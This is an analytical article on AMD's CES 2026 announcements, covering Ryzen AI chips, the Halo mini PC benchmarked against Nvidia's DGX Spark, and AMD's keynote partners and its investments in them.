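AMD's AI PC chips contain three kinds of processor. The CPU runs the operating system, ordinary programs and the tools an AI agent uses, while the GPU usually runs big language models and image generators. The NPU (neural processing unit) does a narrower range of AI arithmetic but uses little power, so it suits small models that run for hours. During a video call, for example, the NPU can blur the background and transcribe speech while using less battery than the GPU would.

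Chipmakers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. AMD defines its figure as the maximum in an optimal scenario, so it is a peak rate, like an accelerator's FLOPS. A higher rating helps with images, speech and reading long prompts, but much less with generating text, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth.

### The Ryzen AI 400 series

The Ryzen AI 400 has up to 12 CPU cores and an NPU rated at up to 60 TOPS. Its predecessor, the Ryzen AI 300, also had up to 12 cores, and most versions had a 50-TOPS NPU. Both NPUs exceed the 40 TOPS that Microsoft requires for a Copilot+ PC, its label for computers that can run certain Windows AI features locally. The extra 10 TOPS may make those features a little faster but don't add new ones.

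The Ryzen AI 400 series reuses existing silicon with higher clock speeds and faster memory. Thurrott's *AMD Launches the Ryzen AI 400 Series Processors* called it "a relatively minor refresh", which is a better description than Su's, who called it the industry's "broadest and most advanced" family of AI PC processors. The owner of a Ryzen AI 300 laptop has little reason to replace it.

AMD planned for the first laptops to arrive in January 2026 and more to follow later that quarter. The PRO versions for businesses use the same silicon at the same clock speeds, with extra management and security features enabled, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Reveals New Ryzen AI 400 Series, Ryzen AI Max+*. AMD added desktop versions at the Mobile World Congress trade show later that winter.

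### Models small enough for a laptop

An ordinary laptop has too little memory for a model like GPT-OSS 120B. Liquid AI, a company that grew out of MIT, makes models that fit on ordinary laptops. In the Rev transcript, its chief executive, Ramin Hasani, announces LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up about 0.6 gigabytes. Liquid AI released five versions on the day of the keynote, including one for Japanese, one for images and one for audio. It tuned them for the CPUs, GPUs and NPUs in AMD's chips.

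Hasani said LFM2.5 follows instructions better than DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This claim covers only instruction following, such as keeping to a requested format or length. A small model can learn to do this well, but it can't store nearly as many facts as a model hundreds of times its size.

Hasani also promised a larger advance, LFM3, later in 2026. It takes in text, images and sound, replies in text or speech in 10 languages, and is meant to respond to sound and video in less than a tenth of a second. In the keynote demonstration, an agent based on LFM3 attended a meeting, summarized it and drafted emails. Su asked whether people could trust such an agent, and Hasani answered, "I think." Keeping the data on the laptop protects the user's privacy but doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes.

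### The Ryzen AI Max+ and the Halo

The Ryzen AI Max+ is AMD's largest PC chip. The top version at the time of the keynote, the 395, has 16 CPU cores, a 50-TOPS NPU and a GPU with 40 compute units, all sharing up to 128 gigabytes of memory. The GPU can use most of that memory, so it can hold large models that don't fit in the much smaller memory of a typical gaming PC's graphics card.

The two versions AMD added at CES have fewer CPU cores than the Max+ 395 but keep its full GPU and NPU. The Max+ 392 has 12 cores and 76 megabytes of cache, and the Max+ 388 has eight cores and 40 megabytes, according to StorageReview. They suit buyers who want the chip mainly for games or AI, which run mostly on the GPU. With the same memory, they should generate text about as fast as the 395.

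The Halo is AMD's own computer with the 395 chip, 128 gigabytes of memory and a two-terabyte drive. According to StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Review*, it measures 15 by 15 by 4.5 centimeters, weighs less than 1.2 kilograms and draws up to 120 watts. It comes with Windows or Linux and preinstalled AI tools. AMD promised it for the second quarter of 2026. The retailer Micro Center began taking orders in June and had it in stores on July 10, so AMD narrowly missed its target for most buyers.

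### How large a model can the Halo run?

AMD says the Halo can run models with up to 200 billion parameters. At four bits each, 200 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes, and the shared scales that most 4-bit formats need add another 6 to 12. That leaves only 16 to 22 of the Halo's 128 gigabytes of memory for the operating system, other programs and the text of the conversation.

A model that fits in the Halo's memory can still be too slow to be useful. The Halo reads its memory at 256 gigabytes per second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the Halo would have to read all of a 100-gigabyte model for each token and could generate at most 2.6 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would take more than three minutes.

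Real speeds are lower than memory bandwidth allows. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* tested Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model, at three bits per parameter. The Halo generated six to seven tokens per second, compared with a bandwidth limit of about 10. If it also reached two-thirds of the limit with a dense model of 200 billion parameters, it would generate about 1.7 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models run much faster. GPT-OSS 120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, or about 2.7 gigabytes at four bits, so memory bandwidth limits it to around 94 tokens per second. In 2025, AMD's *How To Run OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B Models* reported up to 30 tokens per second on a PC with the 395, which is faster than most people read. The reported speed is below the limit partly because the model stores some parameters in a larger format and the GPU also has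 to read the conversation's working data. The "up to 200 billion parameters" figure is accurate for memory, but it is useful only for mixture-of-experts models, which now include most large open models.

A local model has no fee per token, but the user still pays for the machine and its electricity. At 30 tokens per second, a Halo running nonstop for three years would generate about 2.8 billion tokens, at a cost of about $1.60 per million with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At two hours a day, the cost would be about $17 per million. Cloud companies usually charge less than either amount for an open model of this size because they share each accelerator among many users. Serving several people at once would make the Halo cheaper per token, but for one person, privacy and control are better reasons to choose it than cost.

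### Does AMD beat the DGX Spark by 1.7 times?

Nvidia's DGX Spark is a desktop computer about the same size as the Halo, and it also has 128 gigabytes of shared memory. Its GB10 chip combines an Arm CPU with an Nvidia Blackwell GPU and reads memory at 273 gigabytes per second, 7% faster than the Halo.

Su made the 1.7-fold claim just before introducing the Halo, but AMD had tested a different computer. According to the footnote, AMD compared a $2,566 Framework Desktop, a small PC with the 395, to a $4,000 DGX Spark. AMD ran four models and asked each one short question, about how long a ball takes to fall 10 meters. The price difference accounts for a factor of 1.56, so the AMD machine was only about 9% faster on average.

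The Halo costs over $1,400 more than that Framework Desktop. In May 2026, AMD reported in *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes* that the Halo was 4% to 14% faster than the Spark, again with very short prompts. At $3,999 for the Halo and $4,699 for the Spark, AMD's own figures give the Halo 1.2 to 1.3 times the Spark's speed per dollar.

Independent tests are less favorable. The table uses the same prices for all rows except the first.

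| Test | AMD's speed relative to the Spark | Tokens per second per dollar relative to the Spark |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, December 2025: Framework Desktop, four models | 1.09× | 1.7× |
| AMD, May 2026: Halo, four models, short prompts | 1.04–1.14× | 1.2–1.3× |
| HotHardware: GPT-OSS 20B, one user | About 0.7× | 0.8× |
| StorageReview: Mistral Small 24B, 64 requests, long answers | 0.90× | 1.1× |
| StorageReview: GPT-OSS 120B, 64 requests, prompts and answers of equal length | 0.32× | 0.37× |
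| StorageReview: GPT-OSS 120B, 64 requests, long prompts | 0.11× | 0.13× |

The Halo's 18% price advantage doesn't hold against every computer with Nvidia's GB10 chip. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo review* found an Asus model with that chip and the same amount of memory as the Halo for $3,999, though its drive is half the size. Compared with the Asus, the Halo gives a buyer more tokens per dollar only where it is faster.

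The results vary so much because the two machines have similar memory but very different GPUs. When one person asks short questions, memory bandwidth matters most, and HotHardware found the two roughly equal with most models. With long prompts or dozens of simultaneous requests, arithmetic speed matters more, and Nvidia's GPU is faster. In Signal65's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo First Look*, the Spark took 3.9 minutes to read a 128,000-token prompt with the dense model Qwen3.6 27B, while the Halo took 21.7 minutes.

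Nvidia's lead is largest in FP4. In StorageReview's test with 64 simultaneous requests, the Spark was 13 times as fast as the Halo on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. The Halo ran this version more slowly than the ordinary one, at 267 tokens per second compared with 407. Its GPU probably has to convert the 4-bit numbers to a larger format before multiplying them.

AMD has since changed its argument. Its *Designed for the Agentic Era* argues that the time to finish a whole job matters more than tokens per second, and claims the Halo coordinates agents up to 34% faster. The Halo does have the better CPU. In StorageReview's tests it unpacked files 38% faster than the Spark and compiled LLVM, a large programming project, in 432 seconds to the Spark's 504.

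But coding agents also read a lot of text. In Signal65's test, the Halo took 106 seconds longer than the Spark to read 32,000 tokens, which is more than the 72 seconds it saved on the LLVM compilation. Most programs compile much faster than LLVM, so the CPU would usually save less. However, an agent's software can often keep text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reread everything at each step. AMD's argument holds for jobs with short prompts and a lot of ordinary computing, but probably not for an agent that has to read a large codebase.

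For some buyers, the Halo's ability to run Windows and ordinary PC software is a better reason to choose it than tokens per dollar. The Spark runs only Nvidia's version of Linux. HotHardware's reviewer would choose the Halo first for a home server running GPT-OSS 120B. Tom's Hardware preferred Nvidia's documentation and wider software support, and said a professional could soon recover the Spark's higher price in time saved. The Spark also has a 200-gigabit network connection for linking several machines, compared with 10 gigabits on the Halo.

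Apple's Mac Studio is a third option. One version reads memory at 546 gigabytes per second, twice as fast as either of the other machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*. In HotHardware's tests, a Mac Studio with only 64 gigabytes of memory generated text fastest with the models it could handle, but it failed to answer a long prompt with the 4-bit Llama 70B within five minutes.

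### The effect of expensive memory

The shortage of memory chips that affected Helios also raised the prices of these PCs. Nvidia introduced the DGX Spark at $3,999 in 2025 and had raised its price to $4,699 by June 2026. When AMD announced its next PC chips, the Ryzen AI Max 400 series, Tom's Hardware reported that Apple had stopped selling the Mac Studio with 128 or 512 gigabytes of memory. The publication also doubted that AMD could reliably supply computers with the 192 gigabytes its new chips support.

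AMD did release such a computer on October 12, though at a much higher price. The new Halo starts at $7,299, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495*. Ten days earlier, Nvidia, by contrast, had introduced a DGX Spark with 64 gigabytes of memory, half as much as the earlier version. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, gives its starting price as $4,999, $1,000 more than the 128-gigabyte version cost at launch.

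| Computer | Date of price | Memory | Price | Price per gigabyte of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Desktop (AMD) | December 2025 | 128 GB | $2,566 | $20 |
| DGX Spark | June 2026 | 128 GB | $4,699 | $37 |
| Ryzen AI Halo | July 2026 | 128 GB | $3,999 | $31 |
| MS-S1 MAX-P495 (AMD) | September 2026 | 192 GB | $7,399 | $39 |
| DGX Spark | October 2026 | 64 GB | $4,999 | $78 |
| Ryzen AI Halo | October 2026 | 192 GB | $7,299 | $38 |

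The MS-S1 MAX-P495, a mini PC from another manufacturer, uses the same chip as the new Halo. TechSpot's *One of the first Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 PCs costs $7,399* (2026) shows that AMD wasn't the only company charging over $7,000 for a mini PC with 192 gigabytes of memory.

At the October prices, the new Halo would have to be 46% faster than the 64-gigabyte Spark to match its tokens per second per dollar. That is very unlikely, since the new memory raises the Halo's bandwidth only to about 273 gigabytes per second, the same as the Spark's. But the Halo can run models the smaller Spark can't. For example, GPT-OSS 120B needs about 61 gigabytes for its parameters, which would leave a 64-gigabyte machine only 3 gigabytes for everything else.

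Eng (2026), in *Meet the Next AMD Ryzen™ AI Halo*, says the 192-gigabyte version can run models with up to 300 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 150 gigabytes, and Engadget's *AMD prices its Ryzen AI Halo PC at $3,999* reports that the GPU can use 160 gigabytes. A dense model that large would run at no more than 1.8 tokens per second, so the extra memory is again useful mainly for mixture-of-experts models. Apart from the extra memory, the new chip is only slightly faster than the old one.

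### AMD's PC sales in 2026

AMD's revenue from PC processors was about $2.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 7% from a year earlier, according to Blackwood. That was 22% of AMD's total revenue, and it grew far more slowly than data-center revenue. AMD attributed the growth to laptop chips, but the revenue figures don't show whether it sold more chips or more expensive ones.

AMD reports profits for PCs and gaming together. They fell by a third, from $867 million to $573 million, probably mainly because gaming revenue dropped by about 40%, to $773 million.

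AI may have helped sell some of the laptops, but AMD doesn't publish separate sales figures for the Ryzen AI 400 or the Halo. The Halo is almost certainly too specialized to add much revenue. Even if AMD received the full retail price of $3,999, selling 10,000 of them would bring in about $40 million, or 1.4% of one quarter's PC revenue.

### The embedded P100 and X100

The Ryzen AI Embedded chips bring the same combination of CPU, GPU and NPU to machines other than PCs. The smaller P100 series began with versions that have four to six CPU cores. The X100 series has up to 16, for machines that must do more computing themselves.

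Such machines often need to run AI locally. A robot about to hit someone can't wait for a distant server, and a car has to keep working when it loses its connection in a tunnel. The three processors again divide the work, so in a car the GPU can draw the dashboard displays while the NPU recognizes spoken commands and the CPU runs the rest of the software. The chips use the x86 instruction set, like most PCs, so manufacturers can reuse much of their existing software.

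Embedded chip sales usually grow slowly because manufacturers spend years designing and testing a new car or medical device, then build it with the same parts for years. Subtracting the revenue of AMD's other divisions from its total leaves embedded revenue of about $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 30% more than a year earlier. Little of that can have come from the P100 and X100 so soon after their introduction, and the division also sells many other products, including chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture.

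## What do the other keynote partners use AMD chips for?

Luma AI, World Labs, Absci and AstraZeneca use AMD's technology to run AI models, while Illumina, Generative Bionics and Blue Origin build AMD chips into machines. Of these companies, only Luma has reported using thousands of accelerators. AMD had invested in five of the nine companies that joined Su on stage, so praise from those five is weaker evidence than praise from independent customers.

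| Partner | AMD products | Relationship | AMD owns a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helios racks | Very large buyer | No, but OpenAI can earn AMD shares |
| Luma AI | MI325X accelerators | Large user for a startup | Yes |
| World Labs | MI325X accelerators | Small user so far | Yes |
| Absci | Instinct accelerators | Small user | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | Not named | User, scale not published | None known |
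| Liquid AI | Ryzen AI chips | Makes models for AMD's PCs | Yes |
| Illumina | EPYC CPUs, reconfigurable chips | Builds them into DNA sequencers | None known |
| Generative Bionics | Ryzen AI Embedded, Versal | Builds them into robots | Yes |
| Blue Origin | Versal | Builds them into flight computers | None known |

### Luma AI

Luma makes models that generate and edit images and video, mostly for advertising and entertainment. Its Ray3 model can create a clip from a description or change filmed footage, for example by replacing the set around an actor. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, said in January that 60% of the company's inference ran on AMD chips and that it would expand its work with AMD about tenfold in 2026.

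By July, AMD hardware supported inference for every major Luma AI model. The company's *Luma Runs Production Inference on AMD and Tensorwave* (2026) reports that thousands of MI325X accelerators, the generation before the MI355X, were serving customers' requests. TensorWave, a cloud company, provides some of this capacity.

This confirms that Luma uses AMD on a large scale, but it doesn't confirm the tenfold expansion, because Luma hasn't published a starting point. Luma also still uses Nvidia chips. In slides for the 2026 MLSys conference, it listed both companies' chips for inference and mentioned "10k across different clusters", presumably accelerators. Luma trains its models on a separate cluster, apparently without AMD chips, so AMD probably supplies a smaller share of Luma's total computing than of its inference.

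Luma's account of its move to AMD is more useful than the praise on stage because it is more detailed. About 90% of the code for its video-editing system ran immediately through PyTorch. Engineers had to redirect one important operation, attention, to AMD's own library. Two to three engineers then needed about two weeks to get the system ready for customers. A second model, which works with several kinds of media, took three engineers about four weeks, although Luma says much of that work would have been needed on any chip. Human evaluators found no loss of video quality.

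That is a small cost for a company renting thousands of accelerators. But the MI325X had been on the market for well over a year, and the MI455X needs new versions of the most heavily tuned code, so Luma's move to the MI455X could take longer.

Much of Luma's planned growth is in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, the Saudi state-owned AI company HUMAIN led a $900 million investment in Luma. The two also announced Project Halo, a 2-gigawatt computing cluster, with installation planned to start in early 2026 and finish by 2028 or 2029, according to Luma AI's *AGI is multimodal and reality is the dataset of AGI* (2025). Datamation's *AMD, Cisco, and HUMAIN Launch AI Joint Venture* (2025) reported that Luma agreed to buy all 100 megawatts of capacity at the first data center HUMAIN was planning with AMD and Cisco.

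AMD (2025) planned to fill those 100 megawatts with MI450-series accelerators. That much power could run about 410 to 440 Helios racks, which would cost $2 billion to $2.4 billion at the estimated prices. Luma's whole funding round would cover less than half of that cost, so Luma presumably intends to pay for the capacity over several years.

On August 31, 2026, AMD (2026) announced that MI355X systems were running at HUMAIN and serving customers. It also said the three companies would begin installing up to 250 megawatts of MI400-series systems in 2027, with the first capacity due in the second half of that year. AMD didn't mention Luma. Jain had said in January that he was excited about the MI455X, but on this schedule Luma won't get it from the Saudi project before mid-2027.

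### Why ten seconds of video takes 100,000 tokens

Jain said that a 10-second video is "about 100,000 tokens easily", compared with 200 to 300 for a language model's answer. A typical video model reaches numbers like this by dividing the clip into small blocks. Jain gave no resolution, but a common design works out as follows for a clip of 832 by 480 pixels at 24 frames per second:

1. The clip has 240 frames, or about 96 million pixels.
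2. A network called a variational autoencoder compresses the clip. It shrinks the width and height eightfold and merges every four frames into one, which leaves 60 compressed frames of 104 by 60 points.
3. The model groups the points into squares of two by two. Each square becomes a token, so there are 1,560 tokens per compressed frame and 93,600 in the clip.

Each token stands for a block of 1,024 pixels. At 1280 by 720 pixels, the same clip would need 216,000 tokens.

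Computation grows faster than the number of tokens. A language model normally calculates each token of its answer only once. Most video models start with random noise in every token and remove it gradually over many passes, processing all the tokens each time. The table assumes 30 passes.

| | Text answer | 10-second video |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 | 100,000 |
| Passes over each token | 1 | 30 |
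| Total tokens processed | 300 | 3 million |
| Pairs of tokens compared in each attention layer | 45,000 | 300 billion |

The last row comes from attention, the operation that lets each token draw on information from others. In a video, a ball's position in one frame depends on its position in earlier frames, so the model compares every token with every other, making 10 billion pairs per pass. The text figure counts only comparisons within the answer. Developers can reduce the computation video needs by training a model to use fewer passes or by comparing only some of the pairs.

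Jain's comparison with a short chatbot answer exaggerates how unusual video is, since coding agents often read more than 100,000 tokens per request. But an agent's software can reuse its calculations for earlier text, while a video model has to recalculate every token on each pass because all the tokens have changed.

Memory bandwidth usually limits text generation, but arithmetic speed matters more for video because a video model processes all the tokens together and reads its parameters only once per pass, or 30 times for the whole clip.

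Video models still need a lot of memory, partly because they consist of several networks. Luma's system combines the autoencoder with the main network, which removes the noise, and extra networks that keep the result close to the original footage. Luma wants all of them in the accelerator's memory at once. Otherwise it would have to fetch some from the CPU's memory, which is slow, or split them over more accelerators, which then have to exchange more data.

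Second, the calculation produces huge intermediate results. Suppose the autoencoder is turning tokens back into a 10-second clip of 1920 by 1080 pixels, and one of its layers holds 128 numbers of 16 bits for each pixel. That layer alone would take up 127 gigabytes, about half of an MI325X's memory. Developers can avoid this by processing the clip in pieces, but the pieces have to fit together without visible seams. Luma's slides list the autoencoder's memory spikes among the difficulties of training on long videos.

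### World Labs

Marble, the World Labs model that builds 3D scenes from photos, can work from a single picture. It has to invent whatever the picture doesn't show, such as the back of a chair. Fei-Fei Li, World Labs' chief executive, said this takes enormous memory and very fast inference. At 30 frames a second, a model that draws each view as the user moves has 33 milliseconds per frame. It also needs some record of the scene, so that a door is still there when the user turns back.

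Li said that World Labs got part of its model running on AMD hardware in under a week and then made it more than four times faster over a few weeks. The transcript at Rev garbles the chip's name, but it was almost certainly the MI325X. The quick start is consistent with Luma's experience. The fourfold gain is relative to the model's own first version on AMD, so if that version was slow, the final one could still be slower than on Nvidia's chips.

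In March 2026, AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) said that World Labs was expanding its use of Instinct accelerators through cloud companies. AMD didn't say how many accelerators.

### Drugs and DNA

Absci uses generative models to design drugs, including one for common baldness and one for endometriosis, a painful disease that affects about one in 10 women. Its chief executive, Sean McClain, said Absci can screen more than a million drugs in a day on AMD hardware. At that speed, the screening must be a computer prediction, which helps Absci choose which molecules to make and test. Only laboratory work and clinical trials can show whether those molecules are safe and effective. Absci was also moving to the MI355X, whose larger memory McClain expects to allow better models.

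AstraZeneca takes a similar approach with small-molecule drugs. It trains models on decades of its own experiments, uses them to assess millions of possible drugs, and makes only the best ones in the laboratory. Ola Engkvist, its head of molecular AI, said the company now delivers candidate drugs 50% faster. Three years of work could therefore take two years if the speed rose by half, or 18 months if the time fell by half.

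Engkvist credited the gain to the new way of working, in which AMD helps AstraZeneca handle larger datasets. Other chips could probably run the same models. Drug candidates still have to go through years of clinical trials, so the total time to a new medicine falls by much less than 50%.

Illumina's use of AMD chips is older and has less to do with generative AI. Its machines read DNA in short fragments, and software then works out where each fragment belongs among the 3 billion letters of the human genome. Laboratories typically read each position about 30 times to catch errors. At 150 letters each, that makes 600 million fragments per person.

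Illumina's sequencers process this data with EPYC CPUs and with FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA suits this job because engineers can fill most of the chip with copies of one circuit that compares fragments with the genome. Illumina's chief executive, Jacob Thaysen, exaggerated when he said these chips were "the only way" to handle so much data, since ordinary processors can do the same work more slowly.

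None of the three companies promised a result for 2026 on stage, so their claims can't be checked against a date.

### A robot and a Moon lander

Generative Bionics grew out of more than 20 years of research at the Italian Institute of Technology. Its humanoid robot, GENE.01, has a skin of sensors over its whole body. The robot runs its software on AMD's embedded chips, and Generative Bionics uses AMD's larger CPUs and accelerators for simulation and training.

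According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Generative bionics* (2026), GENE.01 was still at the design stage when Daniele Pucci, the chief executive, presented it at CES as ready for release, and the company finished a working prototype only in the following six months. Generative Bionics (2026) announced the working robot on July 20 and planned to show it at AMD's event in San Francisco two days later. The robot's skin detects touch, pressure, temperature and nearby objects, so it can react before it bumps into someone.

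Pucci had also said the company would manufacture its first commercial humanoid in the second half of 2026 and was working with a leading steel manufacturer. The first industrial project the company described in July was with the shipbuilder Fincantieri, for a version with welding tools instead of hands. The company had hired a former Ferrari plant manager to run production, but it gave no production date or number of robots. Going from a design to a working humanoid in six months is fast, although the team had built several earlier robots. The prototype still needs much more development before it can weld safely in a shipyard every day.

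Blue Origin is using AMD's Versal chips in the flight computer of its MK2 lander, which it hopes will carry astronauts to the Moon as early as 2028. Versal chips combine CPU cores with reconfigurable circuits, and many also have AI units. John Couluris, who leads the lunar program, said the chips save weight and power and tolerate deep-space radiation.

A lander needs its own computing because a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel from the Moon to Earth and back. At a descent speed of 30 meters per second, the lander would fall nearly 80 meters in that time. Couluris wants AI to help astronauts find a landing site and avoid hazards. He also hopes to put a radio telescope on the far side, where the Moon blocks interference from Earth, and have AI on site choose where the telescope looks next.

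By January, Blue Origin had built development computers with the chips and used them to simulate a complete landing. Couluris said this had saved months. The simulation is a good way to test the software and whether the computer is fast enough, but the hardware still has to survive launch and radiation, and that test will come at least two years after the keynote.

### AMD's stakes in its partners

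AMD invests in startups through AMD Ventures, which it says has more than 70 portfolio companies and over $2 billion invested in AI. Five of those companies appeared in the keynote.

| Company | AMD's investment | Size of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | Led the round, December 2024 | $250 million |
| Absci | Bought shares, January 2025 | $20 million |
| Luma AI | Joined the round, November 2025 | $900 million |
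| Generative Bionics | Joined the round, December 2025 | $81 million |
| World Labs | Joined a round before CES and another in February 2026 | $1 billion (February) |

Maginative's *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture* (2024) puts Liquid AI's valuation in that round at $2.3 billion. Luma's was more than $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI developer Luma AI raises $900M in funding* (2025). The Absci figure comes from the investment database PipeSeed. For the other four companies, the table shows the total from all investors, and AMD's share isn't public. Luma called AMD's participation "significant".

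McClain was the only guest who mentioned AMD's investment on stage. The audience would have had to know about the others already.

AMD's stakes in these companies give them a reason to speak well of it, and some of the money it invests can return as sales. The clearest example is Luma, which AMD invested in and which rents AMD accelerators from TensorWave. F4 Fund lists both TensorWave and Vultr, the buyer of HPE's first Helios racks, as AMD Ventures investments. That makes Vultr's $1.2 billion order somewhat weaker evidence of independent demand.

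But an investment doesn't make an endorsement false. Luma and World Labs compete on the speed and price of their models, so choosing bad chips would badly hurt their business. Jain said Luma chose AMD in early 2024, well before the $900 million round, so AMD may have invested partly because Luma was already a customer. World Labs (2026) named both AMD and Nvidia as investors in its February round, so the company has ties to both chipmakers.

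The larger problem is that no guest was both independent of AMD and a user of a named AMD accelerator, the product that most of the keynote was about. Illumina, AstraZeneca and Blue Origin have no known financial tie to AMD, but Illumina and Blue Origin described other kinds of chips, and AstraZeneca named no product.

Microsoft's endorsement would have been more convincing, because a customer that has already left AMD once is more likely to have judged the new product on its merits. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X because of unreliable Samsung memory and poor software, skipped the next two accelerators, and then decided to deploy Helios.

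### The Genesis Mission and Lux

The Genesis Mission, the federal program for AI in research, began in late 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the CES audience that it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. That would take growth of about 7% a year. Kratsios didn't say how the government would measure that growth.

The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform. Kratsios described this as a closed loop, which normally means that a model proposes an experiment, a laboratory or simulation runs it, and the result improves the model's next proposal. The priorities include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical minerals and semiconductors. AMD was in the first group of companies to join, and Kratsios planned to add more federal agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health.

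AMD's main contribution is two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery, which it is building with the department, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, HPE and Oracle. Su called Lux the first US "AI factory" dedicated to science and said it would come online early in 2026.

Lux may have missed that date. StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* reports that in July, Thomas Zacharia, an AMD senior vice president, still said Lux "will give researchers" a place to combine simulation, AI and data. He added that AMD was ready to work with funded research teams. His use of the future tense suggests that Lux wasn't yet in full use, though it could have been running by then without being open to most researchers.

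### The education pledge

Kratsios also promoted a White House campaign for AI education, which more than 200 organizations had joined by January. AMD is contributing $150 million, about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue, to programs that bring AI into classrooms and communities. Su said AMD would also offer free online courses to more than 150,000 students in 2026.

AMD and Hack Club, a network of coding clubs for teenagers, had already run a robotics campaign that more than 15,000 high school students signed up for. The three winners had never trained an AI model before. They trained their drink-serving robot on MI300X accelerators in AMD's cloud and ran it from a Ryzen AI laptop with three cameras. When the robot missed a can, it tried again, although they hadn't programmed it to.

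The winners' grants came to $60,000, or 0.04% of the pledge. AMD didn't say at CES when it would spend the rest, or how much would be cash rather than equipment, cloud time and course material. The split matters to schools because they need cash to pay teachers, while a donated course costs AMD little for each extra student.
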